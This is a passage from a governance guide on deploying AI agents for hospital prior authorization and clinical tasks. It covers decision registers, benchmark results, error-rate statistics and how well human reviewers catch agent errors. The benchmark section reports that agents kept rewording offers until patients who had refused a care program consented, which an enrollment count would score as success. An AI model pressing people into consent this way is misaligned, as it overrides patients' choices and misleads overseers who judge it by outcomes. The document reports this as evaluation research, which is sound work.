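|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an order needs authorization | Open a request, or let the order go ahead without one | A3 | Major: nobody may notice until the insurer refuses to pay | Schedulers check planned procedures two days ahead | Director of patient access |
| Whether to ask for an urgent review | Urgent or standard request | A3 | Major: nobody can recover the lost days | The doctor can mark the order as urgent | Physician adviser |
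| Whether to withhold an urgent request | Send it, wait for a missing document, or hand it to a nurse | A3 | Catastrophic: nobody else knows that it is waiting | None | Physician adviser |
| Which records to attach | Any selection from the chart | A3, although a clerk presses "submit" | Major: the clerk cannot see what is missing | The clerk reads the attached records | Nurse manager, case management |
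| How to answer the insurer's questions | Answer from the chart, or ask the doctor | A2 | Major: a false answer may lead to a denial or a fraud allegation | A nurse checks each answer against the chart | Nurse manager, case management |
| What status message to send the patient | "Received", "approved", "denied", or no message | A3, with fixed wording | Major: the family may act before anyone corrects it | The message includes a phone number | Director of patient access |
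| What to do after a denial | Appeal, resubmit, ask for a call between doctors, or close the case | A3 under $500, A2 above | Major: the deadline for appeal may pass | Weekly report of denials | Physician adviser |
| What the appeal argues | Which evidence and criteria to cite | A2 | Major: a weak appeal may leave the patient without care | A specialist checks each draft | Appeals manager |

**Withholding an urgent request** is the most dangerous decision in the table, and the easiest to leave out because the agent does nothing. Under Medicare Advantage, a request is urgent if waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover. The insurer then has 72 hours to answer instead of seven days. But the time limit starts only when the insurer receives the request, so no deadline applies while the agent waits for a therapist's note. Meanwhile, the hospital's queue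 shows an open case that seems to be in progress.

A nurse manager, rather than someone in IT, is responsible for the row on attaching records because a nurse can tell which missing note would matter to the insurer.

Choosing which status message to send is a decision, though a team might not think of it as one. Suppose the agent tells the hip patient's daughter that the stay is approved when the insurer has only confirmed receiving the request. The family may give up a place that another facility was holding. If the agent wrongly tells her that the stay was denied, the family may take the patient home. Fixed wording stops the agent from inventing an explanation, but the agent still chooses which message to send.

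Teams will disagree about how finely to divide the register, but a workable rule is to split a row only when some of its cases have different stakes, a different safeguard or a different owner. Urgent requests have their own row because their stakes are higher. Withholding a request for a routine scan would usually delay the scan by a few days and do little harm.

### Who may permit a decision, and who answers for it

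The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of American doctors, published a governance framework for clinical agents in October 2026. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. The AMA's underlying principle is that an agent needs supporting evidence before it takes on a clinical function and must keep performing well afterward. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, adds that the questions are meant to guide liability and licensure.

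The AMA wrote the framework for clinical work, but its questions about tasks and situations also fit the register's permission column. An entry of "A3" covers only the task. The hospital also has to write down when the permission applies, and should scrutinize these limits as closely as the permission level. In the register above, the agent may close a denied case on its own if less than $500 is at stake. A better limit would let it close a case only when the patient has already had the treatment and owes nothing.

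The principle about evidence also suggests that each A3 entry should cite the test results that justify it. A decision without such results should stay at A2 until the hospital has them.

The owner column shows who is accountable. On October 29, 2026, the AMA followed up with a framework on liability. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as the association's view of how different parties should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI. When a hospital fills in the column, it helps to separate decisions, actions and failures. If an urgent request sits unsent for four days, the physician adviser may have approved a poor rule about when to wait, the vendor's software may have ignored a good one, or the IT department may have let the connection to the insurer fail.

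The register should still name one owner per row, much as DeRosier and colleagues make one person responsible for each remedy. The owner has to notice when a decision is going wrong and must have the authority to switch it off. The owner may not be the party who pays damages, because contracts, insurance and the courts settle legal liability. A table cannot change that liability, but the hospital can check that its contract with the vendor doesn't contradict the table. The AMA's frameworks are positions, not law. The association represents doctors, who have an interest in not being blamed for software that someone else chose, so hospitals and vendors may see the division of responsibility differently.

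Owners need an executive above them who can settle disputes. The AMA's toolkit, built with Manatt, starts with executive accountability before moving on to policies and vendors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*. Without such an executive, the physician adviser and the director of patient access could each assume the other was watching the held requests.

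### When the agent chooses its own path

The most serious objection to this procedure is that it suits older software, which follows fixed steps that can be drawn in a diagram. An agent chooses its own steps, and may choose different ones for two patients whose cases look the same. If it has 12 tools and takes up to 30 steps, there are more than 10^32 possible sequences, too many for any team to draw.

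Every route through the workflow uses the same tools and leads to one of a few end states, so the team does not need to examine every route. The prior-authorization agent can affect a case only through its 12 tools, so the team can examine each tool and ask what the agent could do with it at the worst moment. The case can end in only a few ways: the insurer approves the request, the hospital accepts a denial, someone withdraws the request, or a person takes over. The team should add "still open after the time limit" as an end state, since a patient can come to harm while a case has no outcome.

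STPA fits this approach well. According to the *STPA Handbook*, a team can begin with an incomplete diagram with at least one controller, one action and one controlled process. The team can then add detail as it learns how the agent behaves.

A broad tool can make the list of permissions meaningless. If the agent has a web browser and a staff login, "use the browser" is a single permission that covers thousands of different actions. The hospital should replace the browser with narrower tools, such as one that can only send a completed form to a named insurer. If the vendor cannot offer such tools, a hospital that uses the agent must accept decisions that nobody can list.

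Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one. For example, an agent that can both add diagnoses to the chart and cite the chart in its requests could add a diagnosis that the notes only hint at, then quote the chart as evidence for it. The insurer and the next doctor would both see a consistent file. To find combinations like this, the team can mark every place where the agent writes something that it or another agent later reads. End states would not reveal the problem, since the case may well end in an approval. Roberts and Kowalczyk similarly recommend watching an agent's early routes as well as its results, because it can reach the right outcome by a risky path.

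### Check the register in shadow mode

In shadow mode, staff keep handling every request while the agent records what it would have done. The team then matches each recorded action to a row in the register. An action without a row is either a decision point the team missed or a permission IT should remove.

Omissions leave no entry in the log, so the team has to find them by going through all the orders from one week and picking out those on which the agent did nothing. If there were 60 such orders and staff sent a request for five of them, someone should read those five charts. The agent may have been right not to act, but the team now knows where it decides to leave a case alone.

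Roberts and Kowalczyk note that nearly every certified health record system already logs who opened which record and when. To find an agent's decision points, a hospital also needs a log of the full sequence of steps in each case, including what the agent read, which tool it called, what the tool returned and what the agent did next. Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that this log has to replace direct supervision, because an agent works faster than anyone can watch.

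A short trial can miss rare decisions. If the agent does something unexpected in one request out of 500, a trial of 300 requests has about a 55% chance of missing it. The later steps are also hard to test, because the insurer never receives the agent's requests and so never replies. The hospital can give the agent the insurer's replies to the staff's requests, or a set of old denials, and see what it does, but the hospital still won't learn how the insurer would have responded to the records the agent chose. The team should therefore keep comparing the log with the register during the first weeks of live use.

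The register also goes out of date. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies calling for audits of AI clinical review tools whenever their models, training data or guidelines change. A hospital can apply the same rule to its own agents, and also audit them when an insurer changes its website or criteria, since the agents depend on both. If an update gives an agent a new tool, the team should add the tool to the list and ask the same questions about it before anyone switches it on, even if the vendor calls the update minor.

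## Estimating how often an agent will be wrong

To choose where to add reviewers, a leader needs to know the stakes and error rate of each decision in the decision register. The error rate is the number of times the agent decides wrongly divided by the number of times it faces that decision. Wrong decisions include cases where the agent should have acted but did nothing.

A product's overall accuracy can hide a much higher error rate in high-stakes cases. Suppose the prior-authorization agent handles 1,000 requests, 50 of them urgent, and wrongly holds back five of the urgent ones. If it makes no other mistakes, it is 99.5% accurate overall but wrong in 10% of urgent cases. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in ten models, each tested in 1,200 simulated conversations. Almost all the models completed their tasks, but their pass rates on triage, judging how urgently a patient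 needs care, ranged from 32% to 88%. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the agent beat Google's general Gemini model on personal health tasks, but that 17% of its summaries had safety gaps.

The error rate also has to come from the hospital's own cases, because its patients, insurers and record-keeping differ from those in any public test. Public tests are still useful for deciding whether to try an agent locally and for showing where to expect errors.

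### Prior authorization in a simulator

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), released in May, tests agents on the kind of work in the register. It has 75 tasks, which agents carry out in a simulator of 20 health-care applications. In a third of the tasks, the agent works for a hospital and requests prior authorization. In another third, it reviews such requests for an insurer, and in the rest it acts as a nurse who contacts a patient and writes a care plan. The agent has 87 tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures and policies. The researchers tested 30 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and gave each three attempts at every task.

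The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 28.0% of its attempts. It succeeded all three times on 14 of the 75 tasks (18.7%). If every task had been equally hard, with a 28% chance of success on each attempt, it would have done so on only about 2% of them. So the agent was fairly reliable on some tasks and almost always failed on others, and a hospital may be able to find out which of its own cases the agent handles fairly reliably.

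Results got worse in conditions closer to a real office. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked alone on 23 of the prior-authorization tasks and completed 30.4% of them. When the researchers had it send its requests to a second agent that played the insurer, the pair completed none, though a mistake by either agent counted as a failure. Most cases did not get past the decision by the insurer's medical director. Five cases required a call between the hospital's doctor and the insurer's, and neither agent asked for one. In another test, agents received 25 tasks at once, as a clerk with a queue would. They opened many cases and saved partial work but finished few, with an average success rate of 3.8%.

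The researchers also sorted all 5,886 failed attempts by cause.

| Cause of failure | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Wrong clinical or protocol judgment | 35.4% |
| Never took a required final action | 23.3% |
| Ran out of time, went in circles, closed the case early or refused to act | 15.6% |
| Misread a policy | 13.2% |
| Misused a tool | 10.7% |
| Fault in the test software | 1.0% |
| Invented information | 0.8% |

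Invented facts are the least common type of error. Far more often, the agent had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

In 337 of the failures, an agent kept rewording and widening its offer until a patient who had refused to join a care program said yes. A hospital that counted enrollments would have recorded these cases as successes. They were 5.7% of all failures, but they could occur only in the care-management tasks. Across the 30 combinations, agents pressed a reluctant patient into consent in about 15% of the 2,250 attempts at those tasks.

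These scores are for whole tasks, so they are not error rates for single decisions. A task fails if the agent fails any check, so an agent could make every important choice correctly and still fail because of a missing note. Some failures are also easier to catch than others. Nearly half of the attempts in the third row of the table hit a 30-minute limit, and staff would probably notice an unfinished case sooner than a finished one with the wrong answer.

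There are other reasons for caution. Actava AI, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, led the work. An AI model graded part of each attempt, and when the researchers switched graders, the best score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%.

Newer models have since replaced those in the original test, but they have not clearly done better. *InclusionMed*, published in November 2026, tested 22 models on the same 75 tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 25.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 16.0%. These scores are only loosely comparable with the original 28.0%, because the software around the models may have differed.

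Better instructions seem to help more. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 written procedures. For the hospital's and insurer's tasks, they also gave it a description of what a finished case must contain, based on that case's own policy and on published standards. The model completed 41 of the 75 tasks (54.7%), with one attempt at each. A hospital may therefore reject a usable model if it tries it with poor instructions, or expect too much after seeing a vendor's carefully prepared demonstration.

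Long clinical tasks are hard for the latest models too. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 75 tasks with raw patient data, such as searching large clinical databases or interpreting pathology images. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, completed 57.3% of the tasks.

### How small errors add up over a case

An agent can be good at every step and still get many cases wrong. If a case takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all ten right in about 82% of cases (0.98^10). With 30 steps, that falls to about 55%. To get 95% of ten-step cases entirely right, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

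Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *HealthAdminBench*, measured agents' accuracy on both individual steps and whole cases. After observing administrative work for more than 100 hours, they built imitations of an electronic health record, two insurers' websites and a fax system. They worked with health-care administrators to write 135 tasks covering prior authorization, denials and appeals, and orders for medical equipment. The agents they tested use software by clicking and typing on the screen, as a clerk would. CVS Health and Cigna are among the companies testing such agents with OpenAI, according to Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*.

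A task has about 13 checks on average, and an agent has to pass all of them to complete the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of the checks but completed 26.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, at 36.3%.

If an agent had an independent 82.8% chance of passing each of 13 checks, it would complete about 9% of tasks. GPT-5.4 completed three times as many, partly because some tasks are shorter than others and probably also because the tasks it got wrong failed several checks at once. Multiplying the pass rates gives a rough estimate of the risk, but a hospital should measure how often the agent gets whole cases right as well as individual steps.

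The HealthAdminBench checks are closer than the χ-Bench scores to error rates for particular kinds of decision. The table shows the share of checks each agent passed.

| What the check covers | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Moving documents between systems | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Filling in forms | 88.9% | 84.9% |
| Writing notes | 74.3% | 84.4% |
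| Taking the final action, such as submitting a request or choosing what to do about a denial | 70.7% | 66.2% |
| Clinical reasoning, such as noticing that an authorization has expired | 61.3% | 77.0% |

Both agents did best at the mechanical steps and worst at final actions and clinical reasoning, which make up most of the rows in a decision register. An agent's average score across all checks therefore overstates how safe it is at the points being considered for human review.

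Scores have risen since then. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* leaderboard, last updated in June 2026, lists two later Anthropic models at 51.9%. Anthropic ran the test itself with its own set-up and says the results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### A clinical agent on old emergency cases

MIRA's developers tested the agent in a simulated health record, using more than 500 real emergency cases from a public American dataset, and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. A second AI agent played each patient and answered from the medical record. MIRA could choose from over 85,000 options when ordering tests, according to Nature Asia. It reached the recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of cases across eight groups of diseases, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

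A real patient would be harder to interview than one who answers from a complete record. The hip patient, for example, might forget to mention her blood thinner. The 88.9% also covers only MIRA's diagnoses, not its other decisions. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), researchers ran a second version of MIRA with three newer models on 546 cases and compared the tests it requested with those in the hospital records. Depending on the model, it requested 36% to 44% of the blood tests that the patients had received.

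MIRA may have been right about some of the rest. Doctors order some tests that patients don't need, and a record shows only what they ordered, not which tests were needed. A hospital will have the same difficulty with its own cases, because an agent's decision can differ from what staff did without being an error.

Nearly half of clinical AI studies use simulated scenarios instead of real patient data, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). MIRA's developers used real records, but no patient's care depended on the outcome. Utah's prescribing pilots have begun to provide data from real care on how often physicians agree with the software.

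### Counting errors in shadow mode

A hospital can also use the shadow-mode trial that checks the register to estimate the agent's error rates. Before the trial, the team should write down what counts as an error for each row of the register and freeze the agent's version and instructions. It should then take cases in the order they arrive, since staff who choose the cases may choose straightforward ones.

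Afterward, a nurse or doctor reads every case where the agent and the staff disagreed, without knowing which decision was whose, and judges which was right. The same person should also read a sample of the cases where the agent and the staff agreed, because both can be wrong.

Suppose the agent and the staff each decide which of 250 requests are urgent. They disagree on 20, and the reader finds that the agent was wrong on 8 of those and the staff on 12. They agree on the other 230. The reader checks one in five of these, or 46, and finds one where both were wrong, which suggests about five such errors among the 230. The agent's estimated error rate is therefore 13 in 250, or 5.2%. If the team had checked only the disagreements, it would have reported 8 in 250, or 3.2%.

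The estimate of five is very rough, since it comes from a single error. If the stakes are high, someone should read all 230.

### What a clean record proves

If the reader finds no errors, the true error rate could still be well above zero. The statistical rule of three puts the plausible upper limit at about 3/n after n cases without an error. After 250 error-free cases, that limit is 1.2%. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a year at that rate would get 120 wrong.

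The rule follows from the chance that an agent with a true error rate of p gets n cases in a row right, which is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. An agent with an error rate of 1.2% would get through 250 cases without a mistake only about 5% of the time, so a run without mistakes makes any higher rate unlikely. Statisticians call this 1.2% an upper 95% bound.

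One error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.9% after 250 cases. The team should not dismiss the error as a special case and go back to 3/n, because special cases will also occur in live use.

The calculation assumes that the trial cases resemble future ones and that errors occur independently. The limit therefore does not cover repeated faults that the trial cases did not trigger, such as misreading one laboratory's units.

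### Errors too rare to count

For severe errors, even a limit of 1.2% is far too high. To bring it down to 0.1%, a hospital would need 3,000 clean cases. A practice with 39 authorization requests a week would take about a year and a half to collect them.

A better approach is to test the situation in which the error could happen. For example, the colonoscopy agent should pass patients on blood thinners to a nurse. Suppose the team writes 100 realistic messages that mention such a drug, including misspellings, brand names and remarks like "the pill for my heart rhythm", and the agent escalates all of them. By the rule of three, it might still miss up to 3% of such messages. If one patient in 200 sends such a message, the limit across all patients is 0.015%. The team would have needed 20,000 ordinary cases without an error to establish the same limit.

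Testing with invented cases works only for dangers that someone has thought of, and only if the cases are as awkward as real ones. Old incident reports are a good source of cases, because a team can give the agent the records as they stood just before a mistake and see what it does. χ-Bench included patients who said no, which is how the researchers found that the agents had a habit of pressing patients.

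To prevent the worst errors, a hospital should also limit what the agent can do. If the ordering software rejects any dose above a fixed maximum, the hospital can test that limit instead of estimating how often the agent would exceed it.

### Subgroups and new versions

An average can hide poor results for one group of patients. In the study that reran MIRA, the researchers' own system requested 49.7% of the recorded blood tests overall, but 79.7% for pneumonia and 16.6% for appendicitis. Whatever the right number of tests is, the overall rate is far from the rate for either group.

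Each subgroup needs its own count. If 30 of the 250 clean cases involved patients on dialysis, the upper limit for those patients is about 10%, not 1.2%. A hospital cannot do this for every possible group, and if it tries enough of them, one will appear to have a high error rate by chance. It therefore makes sense to choose a few groups in advance, such as patients for whom an error would be more serious, who need an interpreter, or whose records come from another hospital. If a group has too few cases for a useful estimate, the team can collect more from past records or keep a person involved for that group.

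A model update restarts the count, because the old cases tested a different agent. The new version may be better on average but worse at the decision that matters. In χ-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 at care management (32.0% against 24.0%) but lower at reviewing requests for an insurer (17.3% against 41.3%). With only 25 tasks of each kind, these differences are partly due to chance, but most hospitals would want to find such a drop before live use.

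Changes to the setup around the model matter just as much. Steel.dev notes that Opus 4.6's score on HealthAdminBench rose from 14.8% to 51.9% when the model received a structured description of each page instead of a screenshot.

A hospital can restart the count without waiting months if it keeps its shadow cases, with the charts as they stood at the time and the agreed answers, and runs each new version on them before it goes live. It should add fresh cases over time, since the vendor may tune the agent to the old ones. It also needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates and let the hospital stay on the old version until the test is done.

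### The human error rate

The fair comparison for an agent is with people doing the same task. If an agent gets 5% of decisions wrong and clerks get 7% of the same decisions wrong, a hospital that rejects the agent because it isn't near-perfect keeps the higher error rate. For most administrative decisions, though, nobody has measured how often people are wrong.

Most existing figures are clinical. Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* reports that Google's AMIE agent scored 58% on difficult medication questions, while primary care physicians scored 48% even though they could look things up. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) reports that MIRA diagnosed more accurately than the physicians its developers compared it with. TU Dresden is the developers' own university, and the physicians may have been at a disadvantage because they worked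 in the German system and the cases were American. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) compared an agent's management of four simulated emergencies with over 14,000 runs by medical students and a benchmark from an expert emergency physician. They concluded that the agent could work as a competent virtual physician in the simulation.

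Human error rates are scarcer for administrative work. One of the few is the inspector general's finding that 13% of refused Medicare Advantage requests, which were decided largely by people, had met the coverage rules. χ-Bench has no strong human baseline. People worked through its tasks, in 21 steps on average, but the researchers used their solutions as the answer key, so those solutions can't show how often people make mistakes.

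Human practice also varies. Insurers' denial rates for prior authorization ranged from 2% to 25% in 2025 (Hughes, 2026, *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*). Insurers cover different patients and services, so the range doesn't show which insurers are wrong. But "as good as current practice" could describe very different agents at two insurers.

A hospital can use the same shadow trial to measure its own human baseline. In the example above, the staff were wrong in 12 of the disagreements and about five of the agreed cases, or about 17 errors in 250 cases (6.8%), compared with 5.2% for the agent. That difference is too small to rely on. If the agent and the staff were equally good, chance alone would split the disagreements at least as unevenly as 12 to 8 about half the time.

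Even a clear difference in error rates would not show whether the agent or the staff did less harm, because some errors may be more harmful than others. Suppose most of the staff's 17 errors were routine requests marked as urgent, and the agent's 13 were urgent requests marked as routine. The insurer would have read a few of the staff's files sooner than necessary, but the agent's errors would have left 13 patients waiting up to a week for an answer due in three days.

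## What human reviewers catch and miss

The catch rate is the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. The false overturn rate is the share of the agent's correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose a reviewer reads all 250 requests from the shadow trial, corrects 4 of the 13 urgent requests that the agent marked as routine, and wrongly changes 10 of its 237 correct decisions. The catch rate is 31%, the false overturn rate is 4%, and the hospital ends up with 19 errors instead of 13.

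A vendor can truthfully promise "a human in the loop" even if the reviewer catches no errors, so the promise doesn't show how many they will catch.

### Trials with planted errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors in AI advice and count how many the reader catches. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that did this in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, including in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

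Physicians with the original advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed advice. This gap understates the effect because the second group also had three cases with sound advice. If they did as well as the first group on those three, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The physicians resisted many of the errors, but the bad advice still lowered their accuracy by nearly 30 points, despite their training.

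*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. ChatGPT's advice again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light signal based on the average rating from three language models from different families. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The group saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

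An experiment by Biro and colleagues comes closer to how a hospital would review an agent's work. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians edited and "sent" AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two-thirds of these, and only one physician fixed all four. They sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without changing a word, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy. In an earlier study of GPT-4's drafts, Mass General Brigham researchers judged 7% unsafe to send unedited. If physicians missed two-thirds of those, about five of every hundred replies would be unsafe when sent.

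### When the person makes the result worse

Many studies find that AI makes doctors more accurate. But a leader deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to know whether a doctor and AI together are more accurate than the AI alone, and the same studies' results on that are often less encouraging.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI assistant called CORA, with passages from its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the counts in the study imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. CORA gave 92 wrong answers, and the physicians ended up with the right one in 31 of those cases, a catch rate of 34%. It gave 644 right answers, and the physicians ended up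 with a wrong one in 67 of those cases, a false overturn rate of about 10%. In total, the physicians who used CORA made 128 errors, 36 more than CORA alone.

These physicians had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. A clerk who only has to click "approve" would probably change fewer of an agent's right and wrong decisions.

Other trials suggest the same thing, but less strongly. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 American physicians on diagnostic cases. The physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw an AI's analysis first and 82% when they saw it after writing their own. The AI alone averaged 87%. The gap between the AI and the assisted physicians could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the physicians did better than the AI alone. The trial followed up on *Large Language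 Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which physicians with a language model did worse than the model alone.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of cells in an image that were tumor cells. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38.

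Human reviewers can still correct a poor agent's mistakes. In Pakistan, physicians in the flawed-advice group received wrong advice from ChatGPT in half their cases and still got about three-quarters of the diagnoses right. A reviewer may also know things the agent doesn't, such as what the patient said on the phone that morning. Written test cases give the reviewer and the agent the same facts, so they leave out much of what a good reviewer could contribute.

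### Older warnings from mammograms and drug alerts

Overreliance on AI suggestions is older than language models. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was fictional and wrong unusually often, so the figures don't carry over directly to a real clinic, but they suggest that experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions.

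A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts they saw in ordering software. Many of these overrides were sensible because the alerts were trivial. But a doctor who dismisses trivial warnings all day may also dismiss a serious one.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The experiments differ from live review in one important way.

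| Task | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Share of those that the physicians got right |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing written cases with ChatGPT's advice | 50% | About 62% (estimate) |
| Answering dermatology questions with CORA | 12.5% | 34% |
| Editing draft replies to patients | 22% | 33% |
| Rating mammograms with a fictional AI product | 30% | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |

Human review can add more errors than it removes when an agent is rarely wrong. Suppose an agent handles 400 items a day and makes one error in every 200, or two a day. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors would correct one and miss the other. The reviewer would also read 398 correct items, and wrongly changing even 1% of them would add about four errors. The day would end with about five errors, compared with two without review.

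People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an American breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. If the same holds for reviewing an agent, the catch rates in the table may be higher than reviewers would achieve in live use, and reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors as the agent improves. However, the physicians in the experiments knew that no patient would be harmed, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

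Extreme time pressure must impair review, since nobody can review a claim in 1.2 seconds, the average for Cigna's doctors. The evidence that milder pressure does so is weaker. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure gave up correct judgments about as often as experts without it (around 7% of the time), but their estimates were less accurate. The difficulty of checking the software's output also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which users deferred to software more as its output became harder to verify.

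A persuasive explanation can lead a reviewer to abandon a correct answer. Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 decisions where a physician had started with the right answer and CORA disagreed. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's passages supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages themselves, so the passages may not have caused the difference. Fluent language could plausibly have a similar effect, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

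CORA had also selected which passages to show, just as the prior-authorization agent selected which of the hip patient's documents the clerk saw. Reviewers can read everything they are shown carefully and still not know what was in a document the agent left out.

Reviewers can also lose skill more gradually, as AI takes over work they used to do. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. Doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers adopted it and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Still, if a hospital stops training clerks to write authorization requests, it will eventually have reviewers who have never written one.

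Reviewers can miss an AI's error because they would have made the same error themselves, not only because they trust the AI too much. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The difference could be due to chance. But doctors often made the same error without seeing the suggestion, which shows that a hard case can mislead both people and software, and telling reviewers to be more skeptical won't fix that.

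### Designing the reviewer's task

A hospital can change the reviewer's task in five ways that should raise the catch rate, though the evidence for them is uneven.

The reviewer can judge the case before seeing the agent's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experimental evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but the clinical results are mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians who wrote their own analysis first did no better overall and scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. But that trial included no planted errors, and its AI was usually right, so deferring to it usually helped. Chanda's physicians all answered first and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Judging first also duplicates the agent's work, so a hospital would want to reserve it for a few high-stakes decisions, such as whether a request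 is urgent.

Putting the source documents one click away makes checking quicker. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. This indirectly supports one-click access, but the CORA results suggest a risk in showing only the excerpts the agent picked. The screen should open the full document at the relevant line and list the documents the agent did not use.

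Planting known errors is the best way to measure attention, and the breast screening study shows that it can work in a live service. Airport security does something similar, using software to project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. For the prior-authorization agent, a manager could add one altered request a day to the queue, with a block that keeps it from reaching the insurer. If the reviewer catches ten of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Narrowing that range to 40% to 60% takes about 100 planted errors. The manager also needs someone to reread a sample of the reviewer's changes, because planted errors don't measure how often the reviewer overturns correct decisions. It is less certain whether planting errors also makes reviewers more alert.

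The case for capping workload rests mostly on common sense, since none of these trials tested a particular limit. A reviewer who checks 400 items in an eight-hour day and takes no breaks has 72 seconds for each. A hospital can find its own limit by planting errors on busy and quiet days and seeing at what workload the catch rate starts to fall.

Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to stop the action. This follows from the definition more than from any experiment, because an error that someone notices but cannot correct still reaches the patient. Reviewers also need to be able to use that authority in practice. If a manager questions them whenever they stop a request but never when they approve one, they will soon learn to approve requests.

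### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can stay aware of this tendency, override the output, and stop the system.

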